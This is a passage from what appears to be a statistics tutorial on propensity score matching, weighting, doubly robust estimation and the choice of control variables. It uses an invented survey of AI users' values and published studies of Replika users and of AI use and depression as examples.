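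Wan is right that the paradox is not confounding. If a researcher fixes the model in advance, the mismatches within pairs do not push the estimate in any particular direction. But Wan averages over 5,000 samples, and King and Nielsen are right that a researcher has only one, where a chance imbalance produces a real error. Closer matching on the characteristics themselves would reduce that error. The disagreement is therefore about precision and how far to trust researchers not to choose the model that gives the result they want. For a survey of AI users, the two sides' advice is compatible. The researcher should stop tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced, report the balance before and after, and choose the model before seeing anyone's answers about values.

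### Matching on the characteristics themselves

The alternatives that King and Nielsen prefer skip the score. Exact matching pairs people who are identical on every measured characteristic, which is rarely possible with many of them. Coarsened exact matching first merges similar values, such as ages into bands or years of schooling into "degree" and "no degree", then matches exactly on the merged values and drops anyone whose group contains only users or only non-users. Mahalanobis matching pairs people by the distance

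√((Xᵢ − Xⱼ)′ S⁻¹ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)),

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two people's characteristics and S is the covariance matrix of the data. Dividing by S puts age in years and income in dollars on a common scale and avoids counting two closely related characteristics twice.

All of these methods give the same 600 pairs in the invented survey if each non-user can be matched only once, because age is the only characteristic to match on and "under 50" is already a coarsened version of it. With coarse age bands, matched users and non-users can still differ in age. Pew found chatbot use little more than half as common at 65 and over as at 50 to 64, so matching within a single "50 and over" band would pair users in their fifties with many non-users in their seventies. Some of the remaining gap in values could then be due to age.

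Researchers also have to decide which characteristics to match most closely. King and Nielsen recommend giving more weight to those with the strongest effect on the outcome. In a study of values, that would mean giving religious upbringing or political leaning more weight than, say, region. A compromise is to match exactly on a few such characteristics and use the propensity score for the rest, as 14% of the articles in King and Nielsen's review did. However, King and Nielsen caution that the paradox then appears sooner.

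None of this helps with the shortage of young non-users. Sävje points out that matching on the characteristics themselves makes the shortage worse, because the two people in each pair must then be alike in more ways. Wan's simulations don't address the problem, because only about 30% of the simulated people received the treatment, which left plenty of comparison cases. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* describes an ongoing debate about whether to match on the propensity score at all.

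### Reddit users of an AI companion

The most detailed application of matching to AI users concerns Replika, a companion chatbot that people use as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people's Reddit posts changed after they began posting about Replika. The researchers measured language about loneliness, mood and suicidal thoughts, not values, so the study is relevant here only as an example of the method.

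The study began with 10,643 people who had posted in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025, and kept the 3,451 who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". It treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of their use, then collected everything they had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

An early version of the study compared Replika users with people who posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and with general Reddit users from forums about films and cute animals. The current version adds a third comparison group, from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The general users had no starting date, so Yuan and colleagues gave them artificial dates with the same distribution as the Replika users' dates.

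The propensity score came from a logistic regression on four sets of characteristics from the earlier year:

- how often people posted and commented, and on how many days
- the 500 most common words in their posts
- the share of their words in psychological categories such as emotion and social focus
- how often their posts expressed depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or grief

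Yuan and colleagues divided the score into 100 equal bands and compared people within each band, rather than forming pairs. They removed people with extreme scores and any band with fewer than five people from any of the groups being compared. Seventy bands remained, with 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 chatbot users, 5,657 voice-assistant users and 6,770 general users. The largest standardised difference on any characteristic fell from 0.42 to 0.23, which meets the 0.25 limit they had adopted but not the stricter limit of 0.1.

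The table gives the average differences between Replika users and each matched group. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91%* | +106%* | +63%* |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52%* | +28%* | +38%* |
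| Depression | +6%* | −5% | +15%* |
| Anxiety | +2% | −20%* | +10% |
| Focus on other people | +10%* | +13%* | +13%* |

The results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts hold with every comparison group, but those for anxiety and depression depend on the group, which is a good reason to use more than one.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much each group changed between the two years and so removes any constant difference between the groups. Loneliness again rose relative to every group, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points. The large percentages in the table thus correspond to small absolute changes. In this analysis, depression rose significantly even relative to voice-assistant users, where the simpler comparison had shown a slight, non-significant decrease.

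Life events, rather than Replika, could have produced these results. A bereavement or a break-up may lead people both to turn to a companion chatbot and to write more about loneliness. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such events, which a year of earlier posts would reveal only if people had already written about them. The starting date is the date of a person's first post about Replika, so some people had probably been using it for a while, and the "before" year may include some of its effects. People who write "my Replika" are also likely to be more attached to the chatbot than most of its users. The matched sample represents even fewer users, because 43% of these people were excluded for lack of comparable people or because of extreme scores.

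The loneliness figures raise a further doubt. Yuan and colleagues report a change of +3% for Replika users and between −30% and −47% for the comparison groups, apparently relative to the previous year. If so, Replika users' language hardly became lonelier, and most of the gap arose because the other groups' language became less lonely. This could mean that Replika users would also have become less lonely without the chatbot, but it could also be an artefact of matching. If Replika users tend to be lonely for years at a time and other Reddit users do not, the users matched to them on loneliness in a particular year will include many who were having an unusually bad year. Their posts will return to normal afterwards whether or not anybody uses a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Yuan and colleagues checked by eye that the groups had followed similar trends before the starting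 date, but a return to normal would show up mainly after it.

The same thing could happen in a study of values that matched people on a single noisy questionnaire from before the users started using AI. Some non-users who seemed as keen on novelty as the future users would have scored high by chance and would score lower the next time.

### Matching different people across survey waves

Matching can also pair people interviewed at different times. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, used a British government survey that questioned 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. They matched people across the two years on age, gender, education and occupation, then looked at pairs in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society than the 2023 respondent. Among women aged 18 to 35 in these pairs, personal use of AI was 14% in 2023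 and 34% in 2024. Among men of the same age, it was 22% and 38%, but the difference between the years was not statistically significant.

The outcome here is AI use, and optimism about AI is an attitude, so this is not a study of values either. Stephany and Duszynski warn against reading their results as causal, because they did not follow the same people over time and could not account for unobserved differences between the people they matched. A woman who was optimistic in 2024 may have differed from her 2023 match in many ways besides optimism, and she may have become optimistic because she started using AI.

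## Reweighting non-users to resemble users

In the invented survey, matching with a caliper and without replacement dropped 400 of the 1,000 users. Weighting keeps everyone in the comparison. It counts each younger non-user as more than one person and each older non-user as less than one, so the non-users' mix of ages matches the users'.

The right weight follows from the definition of the propensity score. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, start from f(x), the proportion of people who have characteristics x. A fraction e(x) of these people use AI, so users with characteristics x make up f(x)e(x) of the sample, and non-users with the same characteristics make up f(x)(1 − e(x)). Multiplying the non-users' share by

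w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x))

turns it into the users' share. Users keep a weight of 1, and the estimate is

effect on users = average of Y among users − (sum of wY among non-users) / (sum of w among non-users).

In the invented survey, each of the 300 younger non-users gets a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and each of the 700 older ones gets a weight of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The younger non-users now count as 700 people and the older ones as 300, which matches the age split among users. The 168 younger non-users who agree with the item count as 392, and the 252 older ones who agree count as 108. Agreement among non-users therefore rises from 42% to 50%, which leaves a gap of 10 points between users and non-users.

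Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because the answers of a few people count for a lot. A standard approximation, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective sample size:

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (300 × 2.33² + 700 × 0.43²) ≈ 568.

The 1,000 weighted non-users carry about as much information as 568 equally weighted people. Matching with replacement does slightly worse. If it pairs each of the 300 older users with a different older non-user, it ignores the other 400 older non-users, and the effective sample size is about 517.

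### Weights for the whole population

A different set of weights makes both groups resemble everyone in the survey. Each person is weighted by the inverse of their chance of being in their own group, which is 1/e for users and 1/(1 − e) for non-users. In the invented survey, younger users and older non-users get a weight of 1.43, while older users and younger non-users get 3.33. Half of each weighted group is then under 50, and agreement is 56% among users and 46% among non-users.

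The gap is again 10 points, but only because it is the same at every age. In the variant with a gap of 14 points among younger people and 4 among older people, whole-population weights give 9 points and the weights for the effect on users give 11. The 9 points would be the average effect if everyone in the survey went from not using AI to using it, including people who don't intend to.

Li and colleagues show that both sets of weights come from one formula. The researcher chooses a function h(x), which sets how much people with characteristics x count in the target population, and weights users by h(x)/e(x) and non-users by h(x)/(1 − e(x)). The target is the whole population if h(x) = 1 and the users if h(x) = e(x).

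### Groups in which almost everyone uses AI

The weight e/(1 − e) grows without limit as e nears 1. A non-user with a score of 0.5 counts as 1 person, one with a score of 0.9 as 9, and one with a score of 0.99 as 99.

Suppose the invented survey also included 100 software developers, 98 of whom use AI. The two who don't would each have a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49. The effective number of non-users would fall from 568 to 184, even though the survey would include more people. If one of these two developers had disagreed with the item instead of agreeing, the estimated gap would be 4.5 points larger.

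These two people may also be poor stand-ins for other developers. Someone who avoids AI when 98% of their colleagues use it may well be refusing it on principle. Unmeasured confounding could therefore be worst in the groups where the weights are largest.

Whether a larger survey would help depends on why non-users are scarce. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random failures of overlap from structural ones. The failure is random if the survey happened to reach only two of many developers who don't use AI, and a larger sample would then include more of them. A larger sample wouldn't help if the failure is structural, for example because every employer of developers requires them to use AI.

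More refined weights can't solve the problem either. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) cites a theoretical lower bound on the variance of estimates of the effect on users. The bound contains the term e²/(1 − e), which also grows without limit as e nears 1. With whole-population weights, low scores are a problem too, because a user with a score of 0.02 counts as 50 people.

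### Trimming, capping and overlap weights

Researchers usually deal with extreme weights by changing whom the estimate describes. Trimming does this by dropping people with extreme scores. A common rule of thumb keeps only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but for the effect on users, dropping those with scores close to 1 is enough, as Yang and Ding suggest in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017). In the example, trimming brings the effective number of non-users back to 568, but it removes all 100 developers, so the estimate no longer covers them.

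The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and Li and colleagues mention a study in which the 0.1 rule removed 90% of the sample. The scores are also estimates, so another sample would change who is dropped. Yang and Ding point out that earlier methods ignored this uncertainty. They replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth one, which lets researchers include the uncertainty in the confidence interval.

Capping, also called truncation, keeps everyone but limits the largest weights. If the researcher capped weights at 10, the two developers would count as 20 people instead of 98. Developers would then make up 2% of the weighted non-users but 9% of the users, so the cap would bring back some of the confounding by occupation that the weights were meant to remove.

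Overlap weights avoid a cutoff. Each person's weight is the probability of being in the other group, so users get 1 − e and non-users get e. No weight can exceed 1. People with a score near 0.5 count the most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly count. *PSweight* (2020), which describes software for these methods, calls this a continuous version of trimming. Li and colleagues proved that, in large samples, overlap weights give the most precise estimate of any weights of the h(x) form if answers vary equally in all groups. In the developer example, the effective number of non-users is 840 with overlap weights, compared with 184 with the weights for the effect on users.

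The table shows how the choice of weights changes the estimate when the effect of AI differs between groups. It uses assumed gaps of 14 points among younger people, 4 among older people and 24 among developers.

| Method | Users' weight | Non-users' weight | Whom the estimate describes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on users | 1 | e/(1 − e) | All users | 12.2 points |
| Effect on users, scores above 0.9 trimmed | 1 | e/(1 − e) | Users who are not developers | 11.0 points |
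| Whole population | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | Everyone in the survey | 9.7 points |
| Overlap weights | 1 − e | e | Mainly people who could easily be in either group | 9.1 points |

All four figures are correct answers to different questions. Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is interesting in its own right because, in medicine, it consists of patients for whom doctors sometimes choose one treatment and sometimes the other. For AI and values, it consists of people whose measured characteristics don't strongly predict whether they use AI. That is a reasonable group to study, but it almost excludes developers, who are 9% of users in the example and only 0.5% of the overlap population. A researcher who wants to know how AI has affected its most committed users should not switch to overlap weights just to get a narrower confidence interval. Liu and colleagues describe a compromise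 that applies the same idea to the effect on users, which stays closer to the original question.

### Entropy balancing

The methods so far estimate a propensity score and hope that the resulting weights balance the groups. Zhao and Percival note that weighting tends to be more sensitive than matching to errors in the score model. Entropy balancing, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed, skips the score and looks for weights that produce balance directly. Among all positive weights that add up to 1 and give the non-users exactly the same averages as the users on the chosen characteristics, it picks the most even set, by minimising

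sum of w × log(w) among non-users.

In the invented survey, the only requirement is that 70% of the weighted non-users be under 50. The most even weights that meet it are one value for all younger non-users and another for all older ones. After rescaling, these are again 2.33 and 0.43. With many characteristics, the two methods usually give different weights.

Entropy balancing still estimates the effect on users, and it doesn't solve the shortage of non-users among developers. If the researcher requires the weighted non-users to include the same share of developers as the users, the two developers who don't use AI again get a weight of 49 each. If every developer in the sample used AI, no set of weights could meet the requirement.

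Groups with equal averages can still differ. For example, a group split equally between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds has the same average age as a group of 40-year-olds. Researchers can add further requirements, such as equal averages of age squared or equal shares in each age band, but each one tends to make the weights more uneven.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a model of the outcome. The outcome model, ĝ(X), predicts how a person with characteristics X would answer without AI, and researchers fit it to the non-users. For the effect on users, the estimate is

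average of (Y − ĝ(X)) among users − weighted average of (Y − ĝ(X)) among non-users,

with weights e/(1 − e). The subtracted term measures how far the predictions are off for non-users who resemble the users, and so corrects the comparison between users and their predicted answers.

If either of the two models is right, the estimate approaches the effect on users as the sample grows, assuming overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The invented survey shows why:

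- If the outcome model ignores age, it predicts 42% agreement for everyone. Users exceed the prediction by 18 points, but the weighted non-users exceed it by 8 points, so the estimate is 10.
- If the score model ignores age, every non-user gets the same weight. A correct outcome model predicts 50% for users, who exceed it by 10 points. The predictions for non-users are right on average, so there is nothing to subtract and the estimate is again 10.
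- If both models ignore age, the estimate is the raw gap of 18 points.

The general reason, according to the review *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), is that the bias is a product of the two models' errors, so it vanishes when either error is zero. Two small errors also produce little bias, but two large ones can produce a lot. Zhao and Percival cite earlier work in which a doubly robust estimator made the bias from wrong models worse. They also prove that entropy balancing is doubly robust without a separate outcome model. It works if either the log-odds of using AI or the average answer without AI is a weighted sum of the characteristics the researcher balanced.

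This protection depends on how the estimator defines its target. The formula above averages over the actual users, but some estimators, such as overlap weighting, use the estimated scores to decide how much each person counts towards the target. *Moving toward best practice when using propensity score weighting* (Zeng, Li and Tong, 2025) shows that these estimators lose the protection. A wrong score model changes the target population, and a correct outcome model can't fix that. Trimming has the same weakness. In one of Yang and Ding's simulations, the true effect was 1.37 in the group they meant to study, but the trimmed estimate averaged 1.49 even with a correct outcome model.

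Double robustness does not remove bias from confounders that the survey left out, such as religious upbringing in the earlier example. Even if both models were correct about age, the estimate would still be biased.

### Survey weights and dropout

Most large surveys come with their own weights, which make the respondents resemble the population. A person who had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the survey gets twice the weight of someone who had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Statisticians disagree about how to combine these weights with propensity scores. *Where to weight?* (2026) lists recommendations to leave the survey weights out when estimating the score, to include them as a predictor of AI use, and to use them at every stage.

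To estimate the effect on users, Zeng and colleagues give users their survey weight and non-users their survey weight times e/(1 − e). If people's chance of taking part in the survey depended only on measured characteristics such as age, e is the same in the sample as in the population, and researchers can estimate it without the survey weights. If that chance also depended on whether people use AI, e differs between the sample and the population, and researchers have to apply the survey weights when they estimate it.

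Suppose the invented survey reached older non-users only half as often as everyone else, so each older non-user has a survey weight of 2. The population then has 1,400 older non-users for every 300 older users, and e/(1 − e) is 0.21. Multiplying this by the survey weight gives each older non-user a final weight of 0.43, and the gap is 10 points as before. A researcher who estimated the score from the unweighted sample would get 0.43 for e/(1 − e), multiply it by 2, and count the older non-users as 600 people instead of 300. Agreement among the weighted non-users would then be about 47% and the gap about 13 points.

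This mistake is easy to make with online surveys, which probably reach AI users more readily than non-users of the same age. The usual survey weights cannot fully correct for this because they are based on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly also lose some of them. Researchers can estimate each person's probability of staying and divide that person's weight by it. If 40% of the younger non-users and 80% of the older ones return for a second interview, their weights become 2.33/0.4 = 5.83 and 0.43/0.8 = 0.54. The comparison group again has the same mix of ages as the users, but the 680 remaining non-users give estimates only about as precise as 236 equally weighted people would.

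Dropout weights work only if the model of who stays is right. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a paper on genetic epidemiology, simulated using such weights to correct for selection into a study. The weights removed the bias when the selection model was correct. When the model left out a relevant characteristic, bias remained and was sometimes worse than with no weights.

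### Two studies of AI use and depression

Two studies by the same eight researchers show how much a result can depend on design. Both measured depressive symptoms rather than values, using the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about the past two weeks that is scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed one round of an online survey of 20,847 people. Daily users had higher odds of at least moderate depression (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Among people who used AI less than daily, 26% had at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more). Odds 29% higher than that correspond to about 31%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. The study used regression to adjust for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban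 or rural residence. It used weights only to make the sample resemble the US population. Adding social media use to the regression didn't change the main result.

Four months later, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, reported a target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it with existing data. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, an emulation on another subject, lists the parts of such a protocol: eligibility, what each group does, assignment to groups, follow-up, outcome, the effect of interest and the analysis. Following the protocol makes researchers fix a starting point and measure the outcome after it. But they still have to adjust for measured characteristics instead of assigning people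 at random, so unmeasured confounding remains possible.

| | January 2026 study | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One survey round, April to May 2025 | Three survey rounds, June 2024 to January 2025 |
| AI users | Use AI every day, or several times a day | Use AI several times a week or more |
| Comparison group | People who never use AI | People who use AI less often or never |
| People | 20,847 | 3,109 followed up, out of 19,099 |
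| Outcome | PHQ-9 score at the time of the survey | Change in PHQ-9 score by follow-up |
| Difference (95% interval) | 1.08 (0.55 to 1.62) for daily use; 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) for several times a day | −0.18 (−0.94 to 0.59) |

According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, Perlis and colleagues suggest in the May study that confounding may have produced the earlier associations. This is plausible because people who are already depressed may turn to chatbots more often, and researchers cannot distinguish this from an effect of AI using a single survey. In the January study, they acknowledged that their results fitted either direction of causation equally well, and that existing psychiatric conditions could have affected the results. Measuring the change in each person's score, as the difference-in-differences analysis did for Replika users,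 removes any constant differences of this kind.

It may also remove part of a real effect. A trial would assign people to start using AI, but some of the frequent users in the May study had probably been using it for a year or more. If AI had already made them more depressed, their scores would have been high at the first interview and might not have risen any further. The May result therefore mainly reflects a few more months of use. This would be a bigger limitation in a study of values, which probably change more slowly than answers about the past two weeks.

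The two studies also defined users differently. In the January data, 3,984 people used AI at least several times a week, and 54% of them used it daily. If daily use raised PHQ-9 scores by 1 point and less frequent use had no effect, a comparison using the May study's threshold would show a difference of about half a point, which is within the May study's confidence interval.

Chance alone is a possible but less likely explanation. The smaller of the two January differences is 1.04 points above the May estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.0 points for this gap if the two samples were independent. The May estimate is less precise because only 16% of participants returned. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them took part in May.

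Such heavy dropout could also have biased the result. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to stop answering surveys, AI would look harmless among the people who remained. Weights can correct for this only to the extent that answers from the first interview predict who will drop out, and those answers would not reflect a depression that began later.

The May study is better evidence about cause and effect because it followed people over time. It makes an average effect of a full point over a few months unlikely, but it does not rule out an average effect of half a point, or a larger effect only among daily users. Researchers could narrow down why the two studies' results differ by repeating the January analysis on the first interviews of the 3,109 people who returned, using the May study's definition of frequent use. If frequent users were already about a point more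 depressed in those interviews, differences in sample and threshold could not explain the contrast. The likely reasons would then be confounding, depression that led people to use AI, or an effect that had already occurred.

Other research on mood suggests that what people use AI for also matters. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults in which those who asked AI about health had 46% higher odds of screening positive for depression. People who feel unwell have more reason to ask such questions, so this association is especially open to confounding. After adjustment, *Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who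 used it for companionship or help with writing had slightly more. Grouping all AI users together can average out these differences, and two surveys whose users have different purposes can then disagree even if both adjust equally well for confounders.

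## Which characteristics to adjust for, and why prior values matter most

Matching and weighting can balance any characteristic that a survey records, but balancing the wrong one can make an estimate worse. Whether balancing a characteristic helps depends on what causes what, which researchers cannot determine from survey answers alone. They often draw their assumptions as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use these diagrams to explain why adjusting for a variable sometimes moves an estimate away from the effect it is meant to measure.

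Age is the simplest characteristic to adjust for because it is a confounder that AI use cannot change. Adjusting for it removes bias without the risk of removing an effect of AI.

| Characteristic | Assumed diagram | What adjusting does |
|---|---|---|
| Age | AI use ← Age → Values | Removes confounding |
| Current news habits | AI use → News habits → Values | Hides some or all of the effect |
| Current trust in AI | AI use → Trust in AI ← Values | Creates a false association |
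| Employer's provision of AI | Provision → AI use | Can amplify the bias that remains |
| Prior values | AI use ← Prior values → Present values | Removes confounding, including some from unrecorded causes |

### Characteristics that AI use can change

Suppose 75% of younger users in the invented survey get most of their news online, compared with 50% of younger non-users. Suppose also 76% of younger people who get most of their news online agree that personal freedom should come before tradition, compared with 36% of other younger people. Agreement is then 66% among younger users and 56% among younger non-users, as in the original table. These figures are the same as in the earlier example of religious upbringing, and adjusting for either characteristic reduces the 10-point gap to zero.

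For religious upbringing, zero is the right answer, because upbringing comes before AI use. But if chatbots led users to get their news online, and online news changed their values, then AI raised agreement by 10 points, and adjusting for news habits would hide the whole effect. The survey answers would be identical in both cases, so researchers have to know whether the characteristic or AI use came first.

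Adjusting for current trust in AI can cause the opposite error. Suppose AI has no effect on values, half of users and half of non-users agree with the item, and trust in AI depends on both use and values. Among users, 80% of those who agree with the item trust AI, as do 60% of those who disagree. Among non-users, the figures are 40% and 20%. Then, among people who trust AI, 57% of users and 67% of non-users agree with the item. Among people who don't trust it, 33% of users and 43% of non-users agree. Adjusting for trust creates a gap of about 10 points where there was none, because non-users who trust AI have no experience of using it to base their trust on, so they are more likely than users who trust it to have values that encourage trust.

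Statisticians call news habits in the first example a mediator and trust in the second a collider. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, lists both among the variables that can increase bias, along with anything a mediator affects.

The same problem can arise in research on loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found less loneliness among people who used AI for companionship. Among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, after adjustment for how often they used it and their social networks. Emotional dependence could plausibly affect both how often people use AI and whom they see, so this adjustment might hide part of any effect of dependence on loneliness or create a false one.

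The usual safeguard is to adjust only for characteristics measured before people began to use AI. A person's trust in AI in 2021 cannot result from using a chatbot they first tried in 2024. Some statisticians go further and recommend adjusting for everything measured beforehand. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, describe two exceptions.

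One is M-bias, named after the shape of its diagram:

AI use ← Job in technology → Smart speaker ← Taste for novelty → Values

Here, owning a smart speaker affects neither AI use nor values, and leaving it out of the adjustment causes no bias. Adjusting for it links a job in technology with a taste for novelty, because speaker owners who don't work in technology are more likely to like new things than those who do. That creates a false association between AI use and values. The diagram is correct only if a taste for novelty has no effect on AI use, which is unlikely. If it does have an effect, owning a speaker could be a weak but useful stand-in for it.

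### Characteristics that affect use but not values

The other exception is more relevant to surveys of AI use. Some people use AI mainly because their employer provides it, and Gallup found much more frequent use where managers support it. Suppose that an employer's provision affects values only through AI use, and that religious upbringing is an unmeasured confounder:

Employer's provision → AI use ← Religious upbringing → Values

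To see the effect of adjusting for provision, suppose that half of people have an employer who provides AI, and that half of people grew up without religion, whether or not they have such an employer. People with a religious upbringing and no provision have a 10% chance of using AI. Provision adds 60 percentage points to that chance, and growing up without religion adds 20. As before, 76% of people who grew up without religion agree with the item, compared with 36% of those who grew up with it. Using AI has no effect on agreement.

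| | Users who grew up without religion | Non-users who grew up without religion | False gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 8 points |
| Employer provides AI | 56% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Employer does not provide AI | 75% | 44% | 12.5 points |

Adjusting for provision raises the bias from 8 points to 12.5. Across the whole sample, much of the difference in AI use comes from employers' decisions, which are unrelated to values in this example and so act somewhat like random assignment. Among people with the same provision, a larger share of the remaining difference in use comes from upbringing.

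In a linear model, adjusting for such a variable multiplies any bias from unmeasured confounding by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in AI use that the variable explains. Provision explains 36% here, so a bias of 8 becomes 8/0.64 = 12.5.

Ding and colleagues proved that the bias also grows, or at least does not shrink, in a wide class of other models. This holds if the variable is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through use, if both make use more likely without strengthening each other's influence, and if the confounder pushes the outcome in one direction. When the two do interact, adjustment can reduce the bias. Adjustment increased the bias in about 68% of a million randomly chosen sets of probabilities.

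Real employers probably don't fit the diagram exactly, because people partly choose where they work and their values may influence that choice. Provision would then be a weak confounder, and adjusting for it would remove some bias but amplify the rest, which can increase the total bias. In one simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for a confounder with a strong link to treatment and a weak link to the outcome increased the bias by about 65%.

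Improving a propensity score model's prediction of AI use can therefore make the model worse. Pearl criticises a 2007 article in a leading medical journal for advising researchers to include variables that predict treatment, whether or not they predict the outcome. Researchers studying AI and values should prioritise characteristics likely to affect values.

When researchers are unsure of a variable's role, Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without it. In their example study of education and family size, adjusting for whether women were born in the first half of the year changed the estimate only from 1.77 to 1.76. If the two estimates for AI users differed by several points, researchers would need other evidence to choose between them.

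### How prior values could explain the whole gap

Prior values are the strongest candidate for adjustment because people's earlier answers are usually the best guide to their later ones. They also capture influences that the survey did not record. If religious upbringing affects AI use and present values only by shaping prior values, adjusting for prior values removes the confounding from upbringing too:

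Religious upbringing → Prior values → AI use, and Prior values → Present values

Suppose the 2,000 people in the invented survey had answered the same item before any of them used AI. Suppose also that AI has no effect. In every group, 90% of the people who agreed earlier still agree, and 10% of the people who disagreed earlier now agree.

| | Agreed before AI | Agree now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
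| Users under 50 | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Non-users under 50 | 57.5% | 56% | −1.5 points |
| Users aged 50 and over | 45% | 46% | +1 point |
| Non-users aged 50 and over | 32.5% | 36% | +3.5 points |

For younger users, for example, present agreement is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. The present figures match the original survey, so the 10-point gap that remained after adjusting for age could come entirely from prior values. To adjust for prior values, researchers would weight the younger non-users so that 70% of them had agreed earlier. Present agreement among these non-users would then also be 66%, which would close the gap. The same calculation gives 46% for both older users and older non-users.

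A smaller difference between users and non-users is enough to explain the gap when the characteristic is prior values rather than upbringing. In the earlier example, a difference of 25 percentage points in religious upbringing explained the gap. Here, a difference of 12.5 points in earlier agreement is enough, because earlier agreement makes present agreement 80 points more likely, compared with 40 points for a religious upbringing.

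Adjusting for prior values doesn't account for events after the earlier survey. If someone goes to university a year later, starts using AI there and becomes less traditional for other reasons, their earlier answers won't reflect that change. The earlier survey should therefore come shortly before people start using AI, but not so late that they already get AI-written advice from others.

### Comparing changes and Lord's paradox

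Instead of adjusting for prior values, researchers could compare how much users and non-users changed. This is the difference-in-differences method that Yuan and colleagues used for Replika. In the example above, agreement fell by 4 points among younger users and by 1.5 among younger non-users, so the method gives an effect of −2.5 points. The estimate is the same for older people. A researcher using this method would conclude that AI had made people more traditional, whereas adjusting for prior values would show no effect.

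The statistician Frederic Lord described such a conflict in 1967. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) retells his example, in which a university weighs its students in September and June. The men's average weight has not changed, and neither has the women's. One statistician concludes there is nothing to explain. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men weigh more in June.

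The two methods subtract different amounts from the present gap:

comparing changes = present gap − earlier gap

adjusting for prior values = present gap − β × earlier gap

Here, β measures how strongly earlier answers predict present ones among people in the same group. In the invented survey, β is 0.8 (90% minus 10%). Comparing changes gives 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 points, while adjusting gives 10 − 0.8 × 12.5 = 0. The methods agree if β is 1 or if the groups started out equal, as they do on average in a randomised experiment.

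Researchers sometimes try to combine the methods by comparing changes among people with the same earlier answer. This gives the same result as adjusting the present answer for the earlier one, as *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) points out.

Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, set out the assumption behind each method. With B for the earlier answer and the other symbols as before, comparing changes requires parallel trends:

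E(Y(0) − B | Z = 1, X) = E(Y(0) − B | Z = 0, X).

Without AI, users and non-users with the same measured characteristics would have changed by the same amount on average. This depends on the scale. If agreement rises from 10% to 15% in one group and from 50% to 55% in another, the trends are parallel in percentage points but not in proportion. Adjusting for prior values instead requires

Y(0) ⊥ Z | B, X.

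This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, with the earlier answer added to the measured characteristics.

Neither assumption is always better, as the table shows. AI has no effect in any of the three cases, so the correct answer is always zero.

| What happened | Earlier gap | Present gap | Comparing changes | Adjusting for the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people changed their minds, and the earlier answers were accurate | 12.5 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
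| Nobody changed their mind, but one in ten answers in each survey was wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 | +3.7 |
| Users were already moving away from tradition | 7 | 10 | +3 | +4.4 |

The first row is the example above. In the second, 70% of younger users really put freedom first at both times, but wrong answers reduce the recorded figure to 66%. Among people who gave the same earlier answer, a larger share of users than non-users really put freedom first, so adjustment removes only part of the difference in prior values. A second question at the earlier date, with independent errors, would reduce the false effect from 3.7 points to 2.2.

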